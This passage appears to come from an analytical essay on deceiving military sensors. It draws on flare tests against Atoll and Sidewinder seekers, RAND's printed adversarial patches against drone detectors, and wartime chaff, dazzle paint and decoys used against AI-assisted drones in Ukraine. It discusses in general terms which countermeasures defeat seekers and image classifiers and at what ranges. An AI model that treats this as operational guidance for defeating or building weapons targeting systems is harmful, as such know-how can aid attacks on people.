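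The hand-built rule was easier to diagnose when it failed. Its engineers had chosen what the missile measured, so a list of three differences gave them three possible causes to check. When one of the RAND detectors labelled the Jeep a building, the detector's owners had no such list and could only guess which features of the picture had caused the error.

Manclark described the test twenty-five years later and gave no numbers. He didn't say how many flares the unit released, whether pilots fired any missiles or only carried them with the seekers running, or which of the three differences mattered most. The missile wasn't obsolete. Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, a history of the Sidewinder, describes the AIM-9P as an export model with a seeker equivalent to that of the AIM-9L, which was hard to distract even with purpose-made countermeasures. Manclark's story is consistent with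 the trouble that the later AIM-9M had with slow-brightening Soviet flares in 1991. He said the same thing had happened to other weapons, still in service in 2012, that he could not discuss. He also said that whenever the Air Force built a simulator of a Soviet surface-to-air missile and then obtained the real one, the two differed.

### Testing flares on a captured copy

Manclark's unit tested its own missile against the enemy's decoys, whereas Air Force testers between 1969 and 1971 had tested their own decoys against the enemy's seeker.

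That seeker was largely an American design. In the air battles of September 1958, a Sidewinder lodged in the body of a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding. According to EurAsian Times, Chinese engineers removed it, took it apart and passed it to the Soviet Union, where engineers copied its infrared tracking, steering and stability mechanisms. The copy, the K-13, entered service in 1960, and NATO called it the Atoll. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, one of the Soviet engineers, later compared the captured missile to a university course in missile construction. By the Vietnam War, according to Young, Soviet espionage had also given the North Vietnamese air force full knowledge of the Sidewinder's specifications.

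The declassified tests appear in the Foreign Technology Division's *Have Cargo Captive Flight Tests* (1974). An F-4 fighter carried the seekers of an Atoll and an American Falcon missile in one pod and flew one or five miles behind a B-52 bomber at 30,000 feet. Once both seekers were tracking the bomber, its crew released one, two or three standard flares. The bomber then turned 40 degrees and climbed 500 feet while the fighter flew straight, and a crewman in the fighter's back seat watched where each seeker pointed.

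Crews cancelled three of the twelve scheduled flights and lost the data from another to a faulty tape recorder. Cooling problems repeatedly put the Falcon out of action. Even so, the results table adds up to 334 valid tests, counting each seeker separately, and in 333 of them the seeker left the bomber for the flares. In the one exception, a single flare at five miles, which seems to have burned poorly, failed to draw off the Falcon.

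This high success rate matches Jackman's simulations, in which flares always saved the aircraft from seekers without a rejection rule. But the conditions favoured the flares, as the report cautions. The bombers were cruising with cool engines, and the flare was about ten times as strong as the aircraft in the Atoll's wavelength band and about four times as strong in the Falcon's. The table shows how quickly a B-52's heat signal weakens as its exhaust cools. Testers measured the top row on one model of the bomber and calculated the other two rows.

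| Exhaust temperature | Signal in the Atoll's band (watts per steradian) | Signal in the Falcon's band (watts per steradian) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 °C | 400 | 1,200 |
| 420 °C (B-52G in the flare tests) | 140–160 | about 750 |
| 325 °C (B-52H in the flare tests) | 40–60 | 200–225 |

If a flare is ten times as strong as a B-52G at 420 °C, it is less than four times as strong as one at 500 °C. In the Falcon's band, the flare's advantage would shrink from four times to about two and a half. A flare might still draw the missile away at those ratios, but these tests did not cover them.

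Cool engines also made the Atoll hard to test at long range. Against an average cloudy sky, it often could not lock on to the bomber at five miles, so the fighter had to close to 3.5 to 4 miles. The Falcon did better because it took the target's direction from the fighter's radar and worked in a band where the engines radiated more strongly.

Carrying a seeker on an aircraft doesn't reproduce a missile's flight. The fighter flew at the bomber's speed, so the distance between them hardly changed before the flares were released, whereas a real missile would have been closing fast. The bomber's crew also chose when to release the flares, doing so while both seekers were tracking steadily, and turned away immediately afterwards. The Naval Research Laboratory's simulation found that flares often worked against the Atoll only within a narrow interval, and a test that always releases them at a convenient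 moment can't confirm or refute that. The Atoll seeker stopped tracking the bomber in every valid test, which is good evidence that it tracks a hot flare rather than a cool bomber, but much weaker evidence that a crew under attack would have survived.

### How close the copy was

The Atoll was a copy of the early Sidewinder, so American engineers had a stand-in for it from the start. The same report compares the two seekers directly, which gives a rare measurement of how well a stand-in predicts the real seeker's behaviour.

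In February 1971, testers in Florida mounted an Atoll seeker and a Sidewinder seeker side by side on a ground platform to find out whether a soldier on the ground could use such missiles. They flew a C-130 transport past the seekers at between 500 and 5,000 feet. Both locked on easily when the aircraft flew directly or almost directly overhead, but neither could lock on when it passed half a mile or more to the side. As the aircraft flew away, the Sidewinder stayed locked on to a greater distance than the Atoll in all 24 passes for which the tables list both distances, typically about 50% farther.

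The Atoll's seeker could also turn faster, following a target at about 12 degrees per second, against 6 to 10 for the Sidewinder, depending on the power setting. An infrared jammer on an F-4 reliably drew off either seeker only when its signal was more than twice as strong as the aircraft's. Even a much stronger jammer had difficulty when the seeker was directly behind the aircraft and did not have to turn to follow it. But jammers drew the Atoll away sooner than the Sidewinder. The testers attributed this to its higher tracking rate, since a seeker that turns quickly also follows a false signal away from the target quickly.

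An engineer who had tested only on Sidewinders would thus have known what worked but misjudged how fast and how far. Both errors were on the safe side, because the real Atoll lost the aircraft sooner and the jammer deceived it sooner, but no one could have counted on that beforehand. Each comparison used only one seeker of each type, so some of the difference may come from the individual units rather than the designs.

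Attacks on neural networks transfer in a similar way. An attack built on one network usually lowers the accuracy of another, but by less, and how much less depends on details the attacker cannot see.

### What a captured recogniser gives away

Engineers with a captured Atoll missile could measure everything that determined how it steered, because all of it was in the optics, the electronics and the spinning disc. They can learn less from a captured weapon that depends on software. In May 2026 Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, reported that Russian forces had taken apart a Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine flies against supply roads, but had not obtained the software that makes it work. The report does not explain what protected the software, and Euromaidan Press, which is sympathetic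 to Ukraine, has reason to play down the loss.

By contrast, the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried an unencrypted list of target categories. What can be recovered from a captured drone may therefore range from a bare airframe to the complete network, depending on how well its owner protects it.

A captured drone is useful even if the deceiver cannot read its software. The deceiver can learn from the camera which wavelengths the drone sees and how much detail it can pick out at a given height. The onboard computer limits the size of the network the drone can run, which helps the deceiver choose a stand-in network. If the computer still starts, the deceiver may also be able to hold pictures in front of the camera and watch how the drone responds, which is the kind of black-box access that NIST's definition allows.

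Knowing the network's parameters would help an attacker, but perhaps not much, since the attacks by Zhang and colleagues lost little effectiveness when the attacker knew nothing about the network. Those attacks were digital, though. Someone painting a pattern on a truck needs to know how it will look through the enemy's camera, so a captured camera could be more useful than a captured network.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two ways to limit the damage from the theft of a network. The first was to keep spare networks. The owner divides the training data into parts, trains a network on each, deploys one and replaces it if an enemy steals it, so that the stolen network is no longer in use. But each network learns from less data, which makes it weaker. Under a black-box attack, a single network trained on all the data kept 18 per cent accuracy, while three networks each trained on a third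 of it kept only 10 to 12 per cent. Zhang and colleagues concluded that keeping spares usually does more harm than good unless the owner thinks a complete theft is likely.

The second was to scramble each picture in a secret way, for example by shuffling its pixels, before feeding it to the network. Attacks worked much less well, even if the attacker knew everything else about the network, but its ordinary accuracy fell by 20 per cent because this kind of network relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels. A drone would have to carry the scrambling method on board, so an enemy who recovered the drone and could read its software would have the secret.

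### Printed patches on a moving Jeep

Adversarial objects can also work outside a computer. Zhang and colleagues mention a well-known example from 2018, a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern made a recognition program classify it as a rifle. But a turtle on a table is close to the camera, and the experimenter controls the light and background. In the trial that produced the Jeep footage, Zhang and colleagues tried the same kind of attack in conditions closer to those of a reconnaissance flight.

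RAND researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with a few buildings, dense foliage and open high desert, while a professional drone photographer filmed it from heights up to 400 feet at a resolution of 1,080 pixels. In some runs the Jeep carried one or more printed patches, and in others the patches lay on the ground along its route. Three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images, analysed the footage. RAND had made one of those sets itself by photographing Humvees, the US Army's standard light vehicle.

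The researchers had full knowledge of the detectors, and their patches had almost eliminated detection when inserted digitally. Without a patch, all three detectors put a box around the Jeep in most frames, though sometimes with the wrong label.

On the real Jeep, the patches had no effect above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. At around 100 feet they did disturb the detectors. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues show, a detector marked one Jeep as two separate objects. That would throw off a count of enemy vehicles, but it might do little to protect the Jeep from a drone, which could still aim at a box around half of it.

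Height matters so much because the patch covers fewer pixels when the camera is higher. As a rough illustration, suppose the camera points straight down and its 1,080 rows of pixels span an angle of 60 degrees. From 100 feet, each pixel covers about 3 centimetres of ground, and a patch one metre wide is 31 pixels across. From 400 feet, each pixel covers 13 centimetres, and the same patch is fewer than 8 pixels across. The patch still covers the same share of the Jeep, but 8 pixels are too few for a detailed pattern, so the camera records a coarser pattern than the one the attacker designed.

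Distance destroys the fine detail that a patch depends on, but a flare does not have this problem. The flare's signal and the engine's both fall off with the square of the distance, so their ratio stays roughly the same, and the flares in the B-52 tests worked at both one mile and five. More distance also gives a flare more time to capture the tracker.

A patch must grow in proportion to the camera's height to look the same through the same lens. One that is a metre wide and works at 100 feet would have to be 250 metres wide at 25,000 feet. Surveillance aircraft carry stronger lenses, so the patch can be smaller than that, but Zhang and colleagues still estimate that an army would have to print or paint patches at least the size of football fields. Patches that large can't be used on moving vehicles, which limits the method to a few valuable objects that stay in one place.

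Attack drones fly lower. According to Euromaidan Press, the Hornet usually cruises at 300 to 500 metres, which is ten to sixteen times the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. If its camera resembled RAND's, a patch would have to be ten to sixteen times as wide for the camera to resolve its pattern from there. The camera would resolve a patch of the size RAND used only in the last 30 metres or so of the attack. The Hornet dives at 200 to 300 kilometres per hour, so it would cover that distance in about half a second, and by then it could hardly change where it lands.

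Zhang and colleagues think that even a far larger research effort would struggle, because the deceiver controls neither the viewing angle nor the scale of the picture. There are reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. They tested one Jeep at one site with one camera, when patches for overhead cameras were a young subject. A pattern designed with coarse blocks, several pixels wide even at 400 feet, might survive to a greater height than theirs did. Woo and Lee's 2026 patch, printed for a car roof, did lower a detector's score, so printing a patch does not always defeat the attack. However, Woo and Lee had complete knowledge of the detector, which an army would seldom have.

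The trial tested only whether a real vehicle could be hidden. Zhang and colleagues left decoys that cause false alarms to later work. The scale problem might be less severe for decoys, because a dummy truck looks like a truck from any height at which a real truck does, so it does not depend on fine detail that the camera loses.

### Failures that nobody designed

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that performed poorly without any adversarial pattern. Its developers had trained it to find a single missile in pictures taken at a slant. When it had to find several missiles in pictures taken from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence was about 90 per cent.

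The gap between those two numbers did more harm than the low accuracy. A commander who believed the 90 per cent would expect one answer in ten to be wrong, but three in four were. Raising the program's threshold would have helped little, because the wrong answers also had high scores. The 25 per cent could be measured only because somebody already knew what was in the pictures, and in war nobody may know that until after the strike.

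Simpson blamed the training data, not the program. Manclark concluded roughly the same about the AIM-9P, which would have passed any test with American flares.

The other story comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) by Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had built a detector for people and spent several days training it on a group of US Marines walking around in front of it. The Marines then tried to reach the detector without being noticed, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two walked hidden under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

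None of the Marines knew the network's parameters or calculated a gradient. They knew that the detector had learned from Marines walking normally, so they moved in other ways. An enemy can often get this kind of knowledge easily, by thinking about how engineers are likely to have collected their pictures. The AIM-9P's engineers had learned from the flares in their own stores, which a Soviet engineer could easily have guessed.

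Both programs are old by the standards of the field. A current detector, trained on many more images, might well notice a person in a somersault or a box that moves. Wider training data makes such failures rarer, but a deceiver can still choose from whatever the data left out.

### The opponent's next version

All of these trials tested equipment that already existed. The Atoll entered service in 1960, and the flares were used against it in the air about ten years later. Those flares worked because they radiated far more strongly than the engines at short wavelengths. The Igla's two-band seeker, which the Soviet Union accepted in 1983, used that excess to reject flares. American crews could not have learned this from the flares' unbroken success against the Atoll.

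Still, the Atoll result stayed valid for as long as Atolls remained in use, because changing a missile's optics means rebuilding or replacing the missile, whereas a drone's owner can load a new network without changing the airframe. A deceiver who tests a pattern on a captured drone may therefore be using a recogniser that the enemy has already replaced, and the change will not be visible from the outside of the next drone.

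Attacks can transfer between networks, which reduces this problem. A new network trained on much the same pictures as the old one probably relies on many of the same fragile features, so the captured version would be a good stand-in. Transfer would be weakest where the owner has added pictures of the deceiver's patterns to the training data. No trial described here measured how much of an attack survives such an update in the field. Zhang and colleagues had both a detector and patches that worked at low height, but they left the continuing contest between the two to other researchers.

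The trials also differ in how much freedom they gave the deceiver. The B-52's crew flew the same turn and climb after every release, and RAND's patches stayed as printed. Only the Marines could study the recogniser and then choose any tactic, and they beat it in all eight attempts. But the engineers had no chance to respond. If they had retrained the detector on somersaults, boxes and branches and invited the Marines back, they would have learned whether the next trick was harder to find than the first.

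## The combat record: from chaff in 1943 to painted trucks in 2026

In combat, both sides choose when to deceive and how to respond, and each keeps its own record of the results. For a few battles between missiles and decoys, the counts of shots and losses are good enough to draw conclusions from. The record of deception against machine vision is only three years old and consists mostly of photographs, forecasts and statements by officers.

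### Chaff over Hamburg, 1943

On the night of 24 July 1943 the Royal Air Force sent 791 bombers to Hamburg and used chaff for the first time. Crews dropped bundles of foil-backed paper strips about 27 centimetres long, half the wavelength of the Würzburg radars that directed German guns, searchlights and night fighters. A strip reflects radar most strongly when it is about half a wavelength long. The RAF lost 12 bombers, or 1.5 per cent. In the big raids of the previous four and a half months, mostly on the Ruhr, it had lost 4.7 per cent. At that rate it would have lost 37 bombers that night.

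Middlebrook and Everitt (1985), in *The Bomber Command War Diaries*, list the losses for each raid.

| Night | Target | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 July | Hamburg | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 25–26 July | Essen | 705 | 26 | 3.7% |
| 27–28 July | Hamburg | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29–30 July | Hamburg | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 2–3 August | Hamburg | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |

Crews dropped the same strips over Essen one night after the first Hamburg raid, before the Germans had time to change their equipment, and still lost 3.7 per cent of their aircraft. Hamburg lies near the coast, so bombers could approach over the sea and spent little time above German guns. Essen lay deep in the most heavily defended region of the country. Chaff probably helped in both places, but geography may account for part of the low loss rate at Hamburg.

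The rise in losses over the next nine days also had more than one cause. German controllers steered fewer fighters to individual bombers by radar and let more pilots hunt by eye over the burning city, a tactic they had begun to try before chaff appeared. On 2 August, ice and lightning in a thunderstorm brought down some of the bombers.

Eight months later the RAF lost 95 of 795 bombers on a raid against Nuremberg, although its crews still dropped chaff. By then many German night fighters carried a radar with a much longer wavelength, and 27-centimetre strips did little against it. But the moon was up and the bombers flew a long straight leg, which would have helped the fighters whatever radar they carried.

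### The SA-7 in Vietnam

The Strela-2, which NATO calls the SA-7, was an early Soviet shoulder-fired missile with a heat seeker and no rule for rejecting flares. North Vietnamese troops began to use it in large numbers in spring 1972. Russian accounts credit them with 24 aircraft for 161 missiles between 28 April and 14 July 1972, or 15 per cent. Russian figures for the whole period from 1972 to 1975 are 204 hits from 589 missiles, or 35 per cent. On those numbers, the missile did better after aircrews began carrying flares.

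But aircraft that were hit often got home, because the warhead weighed little more than a kilogram. Western counts attribute roughly 50 aircraft losses to the missile over the whole war. If the Russian figure for launches and the Western one for losses are both right, the 428 missiles fired after mid-July 1972 brought down about 26 aircraft, or 6 per cent. The missile's success rate either more than doubled or fell by more than half, depending on whose figures one uses and whether they count hits or losses.

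The lower figure is more plausible because losses are easier to verify than hits. It also fits Jackman's simulations, in which flares always beat a seeker with no rejection rule. But flares were only one of several changes. Pilots of slow spotter planes climbed out of the missile's reach, and mechanics fitted helicopters with ducts that turned the hot exhaust up into the rotor's wash. After January 1973 the gunners were shooting at South Vietnamese aircraft, whose crews had different habits.

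Aircraft speed also mattered. In the October 1973 war, Egyptian and Syrian soldiers fired thousands of these missiles, mostly at Israeli jets, and brought down only a handful.

### Fifty missiles and no hits

In the same war, Syrian and Egyptian boats fired about fifty Soviet Styx missiles at Israeli missile boats and none hit, which looks like the clearest result in the whole seeker record. The Styx flew towards a ship's position and then switched on its own radar to find the ship. Egyptian boats had sunk the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with four Styx missiles in 1967, and Indian boats had used the missile to sink Pakistani ships off Karachi in December 1971.

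*The Boats of Cherbourg* (Rabinovich, 1988) describes how the Israeli engineer Herut Tsemach prepared a defence after the loss of the *Eilat*. Tsemach had no Styx missile to examine, so he estimated its radar's behaviour from other evidence. Israel's missile boats then carried chaff rockets and jammers based on that estimate.

If each missile had an independent chance of hitting, fifty misses in a row would put that chance below 6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the missiles were not independent, because boats fired them in salvos, at the same targets and in the same conditions. The Israeli boats were also fast and small, so the Styx might have failed to find them even without deception. Their size alone is a weak explanation, because in 1971 Indian boats sank the minesweeper *Muhafiz*, which at about 44 metres was practically the same length as the Israeli boats, though it was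 much slower.

The effect of firing range is harder to dismiss. The Styx could fly about twice as far as the Israeli Gabriel missile. Off the Egyptian coast at Baltim, the Egyptian boats fired from near the Styx's maximum range and then turned for home, so the Israeli crews had time to launch chaff, jam and manoeuvre, and then to give chase. The Egyptians chose the firing range, which a trial would have fixed in advance, and their choice probably helped the chaff work.

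So the fifty misses are good evidence that the combination of chaff, jamming, speed and a hesitant opponent worked, but little evidence of what chaff would have done alone.

### One miss over Syria

On 18 June 2017 Lieutenant Commander Michael Tremel of the US Navy fired an AIM-9X, the newest Sidewinder, at a Syrian Su-22 bomber that had attacked American-backed forces near Tabqa. The missile missed. Tremel then destroyed the Su-22 with a radar-guided missile.

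The miss attracted attention because the AIM-9X has an imaging seeker, and the open literature describes no cheap decoy for seekers of that kind. Several aviation writers concluded that the missile had followed the Su-22's flares, and some recalled Manclark's story of the AIM-9P that ignored American flares and chased Soviet ones. Tremel told a convention of naval aviators that autumn that he had lost sight of the missile's smoke trail and did not know what had become of it. The Navy has published no cause.

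Suppose one AIM-9X in twenty fails for some mechanical reason. If Syrian flares also defeat one in twenty, a single miss is equally likely to have either cause. If they defeat one in two, flares are ten times as likely to be the cause. The conclusion depends on how often the flares work, which nobody outside the Navy and the manufacturer knows, and one shot is not enough to estimate it.

An AIM-9X can miss a target that uses no countermeasures. In February 2023 American fighters fired five of the missiles at a Chinese balloon and three other objects over North America, none of which released flares. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, said that one missile had missed over Lake Huron. A small, cool object is a hard target for a heat seeker, so the miss is weak evidence of how the missile performs against a jet.

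### Tyres on bombers

The record against machine vision begins in about August 2023, when Russian ground crews started to lay old tyres over the wings and bodies of bombers parked in the open. Observers suggested that the tyres might shield the aircraft from small explosive charges, change their heat signature, or confuse image-guided missiles. The War Zone, an American defence publication, argued for the last explanation. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, treats a remark by Schuyler Moore in September 2024 as confirmation.

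Moore was then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. She gave the tyres as an unclassified example in a discussion of AI and its data. She said models often have difficulty finding an aircraft from above once there are tyres on its wings.

That is weaker evidence than it seems. Some cruise missiles compare the camera's view with a stored picture of the target, a different technique from a network trained on thousands of labelled aircraft, and tyres could disrupt one without disrupting the other. Moore was talking about computer vision models in general and did not report a test result or describe a missile that had gone astray. Someone with her job may well have seen such results, but no figures are public.

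On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit Russian bombers that had tyres on their wings. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had launched the small drones from trucks hidden near several Russian air bases. The SBU said it had trained software on Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum so that a drone could finish its attack if it lost contact, but pilots were steering the drones by video. A person can recognise a bomber with tyres on it, so we can't infer from these hits how tyres affect a recogniser.

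The SBU claimed that the attack hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that it hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10 of them.

Russian forces have also tried to cause the opposite error. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, they painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on their bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

### Zebra trucks and the Hornet

In spring 2026 Ukrainian units began to attack supply trucks far behind the front. One of their main weapons was the Hornet, a drone that RFE/RL reports is made of polystyrene and costs about $6,000. An officer of the Azov Corps explained the campaign in Altman (2026), *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. The basic Hornet flies up to 50 kilometres. Azov's technicians changed the engine and added satellite and other links, and the modified drones reach 250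 kilometres.

Each unit sends its drones along an assigned stretch of road to hunt for the vehicles and cargoes that intelligence officers have told it matter most. Software helps the drone navigate, picks out possible targets and guides the final approach. According to the officer, the software can do all of this without a person, which lets one crew launch several drones at once, but Azov's policy is that the operator decides whether to strike.

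Pictures of striped Russian trucks began to circulate at the end of May. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* dates a report of a painted KAMAZ to 30 May. The next day, a Russian site said in *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) that the paint was meant to counter the Hornet's optics. Newdick identified two patterns on KAMAZ and Ural trucks, one of roughly straight stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both patterns covered almost the whole truck, including the wheels.

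The paint came to be called dazzle paint, after the geometric patterns that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. His patterns were meant instead to make it harder for a submarine commander to estimate a ship's course and speed before firing a torpedo. Their effect was unclear even after more than a year of war experience with a simple yes-or-no outcome. By British figures, 72 per cent of attacks on painted ships in the first quarter of 1918 ended in damage or sinking, against 62 per cent for unpainted ships. In the second quarter, the figures were 60 per cent for painted ships and 68 per cent for unpainted ships.

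Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that striped paint on trucks works by pushing them out of distribution. His laboratory wrote in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that zebra-striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data at all. The stripes therefore do not have to mislead anyone about speed. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy gave RFE/RL a reason why military classifiers may be especially exposed. Their owners want them to stay narrow, so that a model trained on military buses does not generalise to school buses. A narrow model is less likely to recognise a truck in unfamiliar colours.

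Humphreys does not expect the advantage to last. The classifier's owner would need thousands of pictures of painted vehicles to retrain it, and then the Russians could change the pattern and start again. The leaf-like pattern may already have been such a change, but the two designs appeared within days of each other and may come from different units.

### What the arguments about the paint leave open

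Ukrainian commanders were dismissive. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos," Major Mykola Kolesnyk of the 422nd drone regiment said on 3 June, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). Six days later the Azov officer told Altman that no Russian tactic yet protected the trucks. Both statements date from the first two weeks, when few crews can have encountered a striped truck, and Kolesnyk was promising future strikes.

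Some Russian bloggers agreed with them. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) collects their reactions. Kirill Fedorov pointed out that the paint is useless if a person is flying the drone. The channel Two Majors mocked the stripes and showed pictures of a striped truck to three commercial chatbots, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok. All three recognised the truck and noticed the camouflage.

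The chatbot test is weak evidence of how a drone would respond. The chatbots are very large general models running in data centres, and someone gave them a picture and asked about it. A drone's detector is a much smaller network that must find the truck by itself in moving video.

The Ukrainian evidence also leaves unclear whether the software recognised the painted trucks. When an operator confirms each strike, a burning zebra truck shows that a person recognised it, but the software may have found it first or missed it. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. The Azov officer said "usually", which allows for exceptions.

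Even if Ukraine keeps destroying the trucks, the paint could be making each one take more of a drone crew's attention. If the software flags fewer striped trucks, an operator has to watch more video and can look after fewer drones at once. Nobody outside the units could see this in the footage.

It also matters when in an attack the paint is supposed to work. Newdick thinks it is meant for the search, before anyone has chosen a target. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, was thinking of the final approach, when the Hornet's software steers. Bold stripes may be easier to follow than plain green for software that only has to track a chosen target.

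Distance also complicates the search. At 300 metres, the lower end of the Hornet's usual cruising height, each pixel of the camera from the earlier illustration, with 1,080 rows across 60 degrees, covers 32 centimetres of ground. A truck 8 metres long spans 25 pixels, but a stripe 30 centimetres wide spans only one, and much of the pattern blurs to grey. At 100 metres each stripe is about three pixels wide. A longer lens would resolve the stripes from farther away. From 300 metres with a wide lens, the paint would work mostly by changing the truck's average colour, and plain grey paint would do that equally well.

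Thermal cameras also limit the paint's usefulness. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection if heat is the main means of detection. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London said that much depends on how the drone combines its cameras and on whether the Russians add thermal camouflage.

Newdick raises the possibility that the paint could backfire, since a drone could learn to look for the stripes, which are unlike anything else on the road. Marijan warned, though, that a system trained too heavily on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian van. Military and civilian traffic mix on only some of these roads, but they do mix on the Russian side. If 5,000 civilian vehicles and five striped trucks pass in a day, and one in a thousand civilian vehicles has markings similar enough to be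 flagged, a system that flags all five trucks would also flag five civilian vehicles.

Neither army has published a fair test, which would compare painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. The closest baseline is a count by the open-source project Oko Gora, reported by Charter 97, of more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May. Nearly all of them burned before the paint appeared. If a later count also covered 60 wrecks, with one truck in ten on the road painted, and the paint did nothing, the expected number of painted wrecks would be six. Three or fewer would still turn up about 14 per cent of the time, which would look as if the paint had at least halved the risk.

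Strike videos cannot replace the count because they show the trucks that drones attacked and leave out any striped trucks that the software overlooked.

### Dummies, and what it costs to believe them

By the autumn Russian forces were also setting up fake targets for drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes roadside positions in occupied territory where dummies in military gear stood in for the small teams that shoot at drones. Analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+, which published the footage, thought the dummies were "likely" a response to drones that find and attack targets by themselves.

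The same pictures have other possible explanations. Ukrainian drones had been attacking the real teams since at least May, so a dummy might also draw an attack from a human pilot. Or it might persuade a pilot to avoid that stretch of road, which would protect the trucks there without fooling any drone into a strike. A dummy works by resembling what the classifier learned, so unlike stripes, it does not depend on a gap in the training data.

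Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, uses customs data from the trade platform Import Genius to estimate that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of inflatable aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and guns, mostly from China. Some imitate the heat and radio emissions of real equipment. The same money would buy roughly 20,000 Hornet drones, so if wasting Hornets were the dummies' only benefit, they would have to draw about that many to pay for themselves. They will need to draw far fewer if they attract more expensive weapons or save a real launcher.

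In early December the Ukrainian 42nd Brigade found a dummy Kozerog mobile launcher standing in plain view. The brigade's spokesperson, Oleksii Falin, explained the trick in Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*. After Russian guns fire, Ukrainian drone crews search for the source, and the first weapon they find may be a dummy, with the real one well hidden nearby. In another case the Russians lightly camouflaged a wrecked tank to look like one that had just fired, while the working tank sat in a better shelter close by.

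This deception is aimed at people, because it depends on a crew that finds a plausible answer to its question and stops looking. A detector that boxes every vehicle in the frame would not stop, but it would be no better at finding the hidden tank. Like most public reports of dummies, this one describes a dummy that failed, since those that worked are recorded as destroyed launchers.

The clearest figures are for decoy drones. Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) describes the unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones that Russia has mixed into its attacks since 2024. Each carries a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar waves and sends them back, so a small foam or wooden aircraft gives an echo close to that of an armed Shahed. According to press reports that Maurin cites, the decoys have made up half of the swarms and cost less than $10,000 each.

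If 100 drones attack, half of them decoys, and the defender cannot tell them apart, a defender using $500,000 missiles spends $25 million shooting at decoys worth at most $500,000 in total. With the Ukrainian Sting interceptor, which costs $2,500, the same fifty shots cost $125,000, provided that each one hits. Ukraine's answer has partly been to make shooting at decoys cheaper, which doesn't require a better way to distinguish them from real drones.

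Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk, describes a fake radio call there in January 2025. Within two minutes, two of the Russian soldiers listening in came out of a bunker to check, which revealed who held the trench. Maurin wants armies to use the same kind of deception against software that sorts and ranks targets. A new false signature might pass as real for a short time. After that, a system trained on confirmed examples would label it as fake, but examining it would still take up an analyst's time or some of the classifier's capacity.

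The call at Pokrovsk fooled people, but Maurin describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". This caution carries some weight, because Maurin founded a company that develops decoys and would benefit from a stronger claim.

### Who is left to report

Many British bomber crews wrongly believed that switching on their identification set, a transmitter that answered friendly radars, disrupted German searchlights. R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence on German radar, recounts in *Most Secret War* (1978) how hard it was to persuade them otherwise. German operators learned to track bombers by the set's signal.

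Crews could easily believe that the switch worked, because searchlights often lost an aircraft anyway, and a crew that had just thrown the switch gave it the credit. Even with losses of 5 per cent a night, 95 crews in 100 came home whether or not the switch had helped, and the lost crews could not report that it had failed. Reports from pilots who released flares and survived have the same weakness. They are evidence that flares work only if we also know how many pilots released flares and were shot down, and how many missiles missed aircraft that released none.

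The drone war has produced plenty of video, but units choose what to publish, and some of the material is false. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) found that Russian sources increasingly use AI-generated and AI-altered footage to claim ground that their army has not taken. A clip of a striped truck escaping or burning would be weak evidence unless its place and date were known.

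Secrecy also delays the public record. The Azov officer would not name some of the drones or radio links in use because the Russians had not yet captured one, and said Azov could talk about them once they had. Brave1's spokesperson confirmed that both sides were adapting their camouflage and software but would not discuss specifics. Outsiders therefore tend to learn about a recogniser only after the enemy has had the chance to examine it.

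Armies hide countermeasures from their own side too. Britain had chaff ready more than a year before Hamburg but held it back, mainly for fear that the Germans would copy it. German engineers had already tested their own version, called Düppel. Their leaders also feared that the enemy would copy it, and restricted the work so tightly that little was done to prepare German radars. The radar operators at Hamburg had never encountered chaff before the British dropped it there.

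## Repairing a beaten recogniser: reprogramming, retraining and combining sensors

One German answer to chaff was a night-fighter radar with a longer wavelength, which mechanics had to install in each aircraft. For decades engineers repaired heat-seeking missiles in much the same way. If flares fooled a seeker, they changed its optics or circuits, and every missile already in store kept the old design until somebody rebuilt or replaced it. Engineers can make some repairs to later missiles and today's drones in software, which speeds up some parts of the job far more than others.

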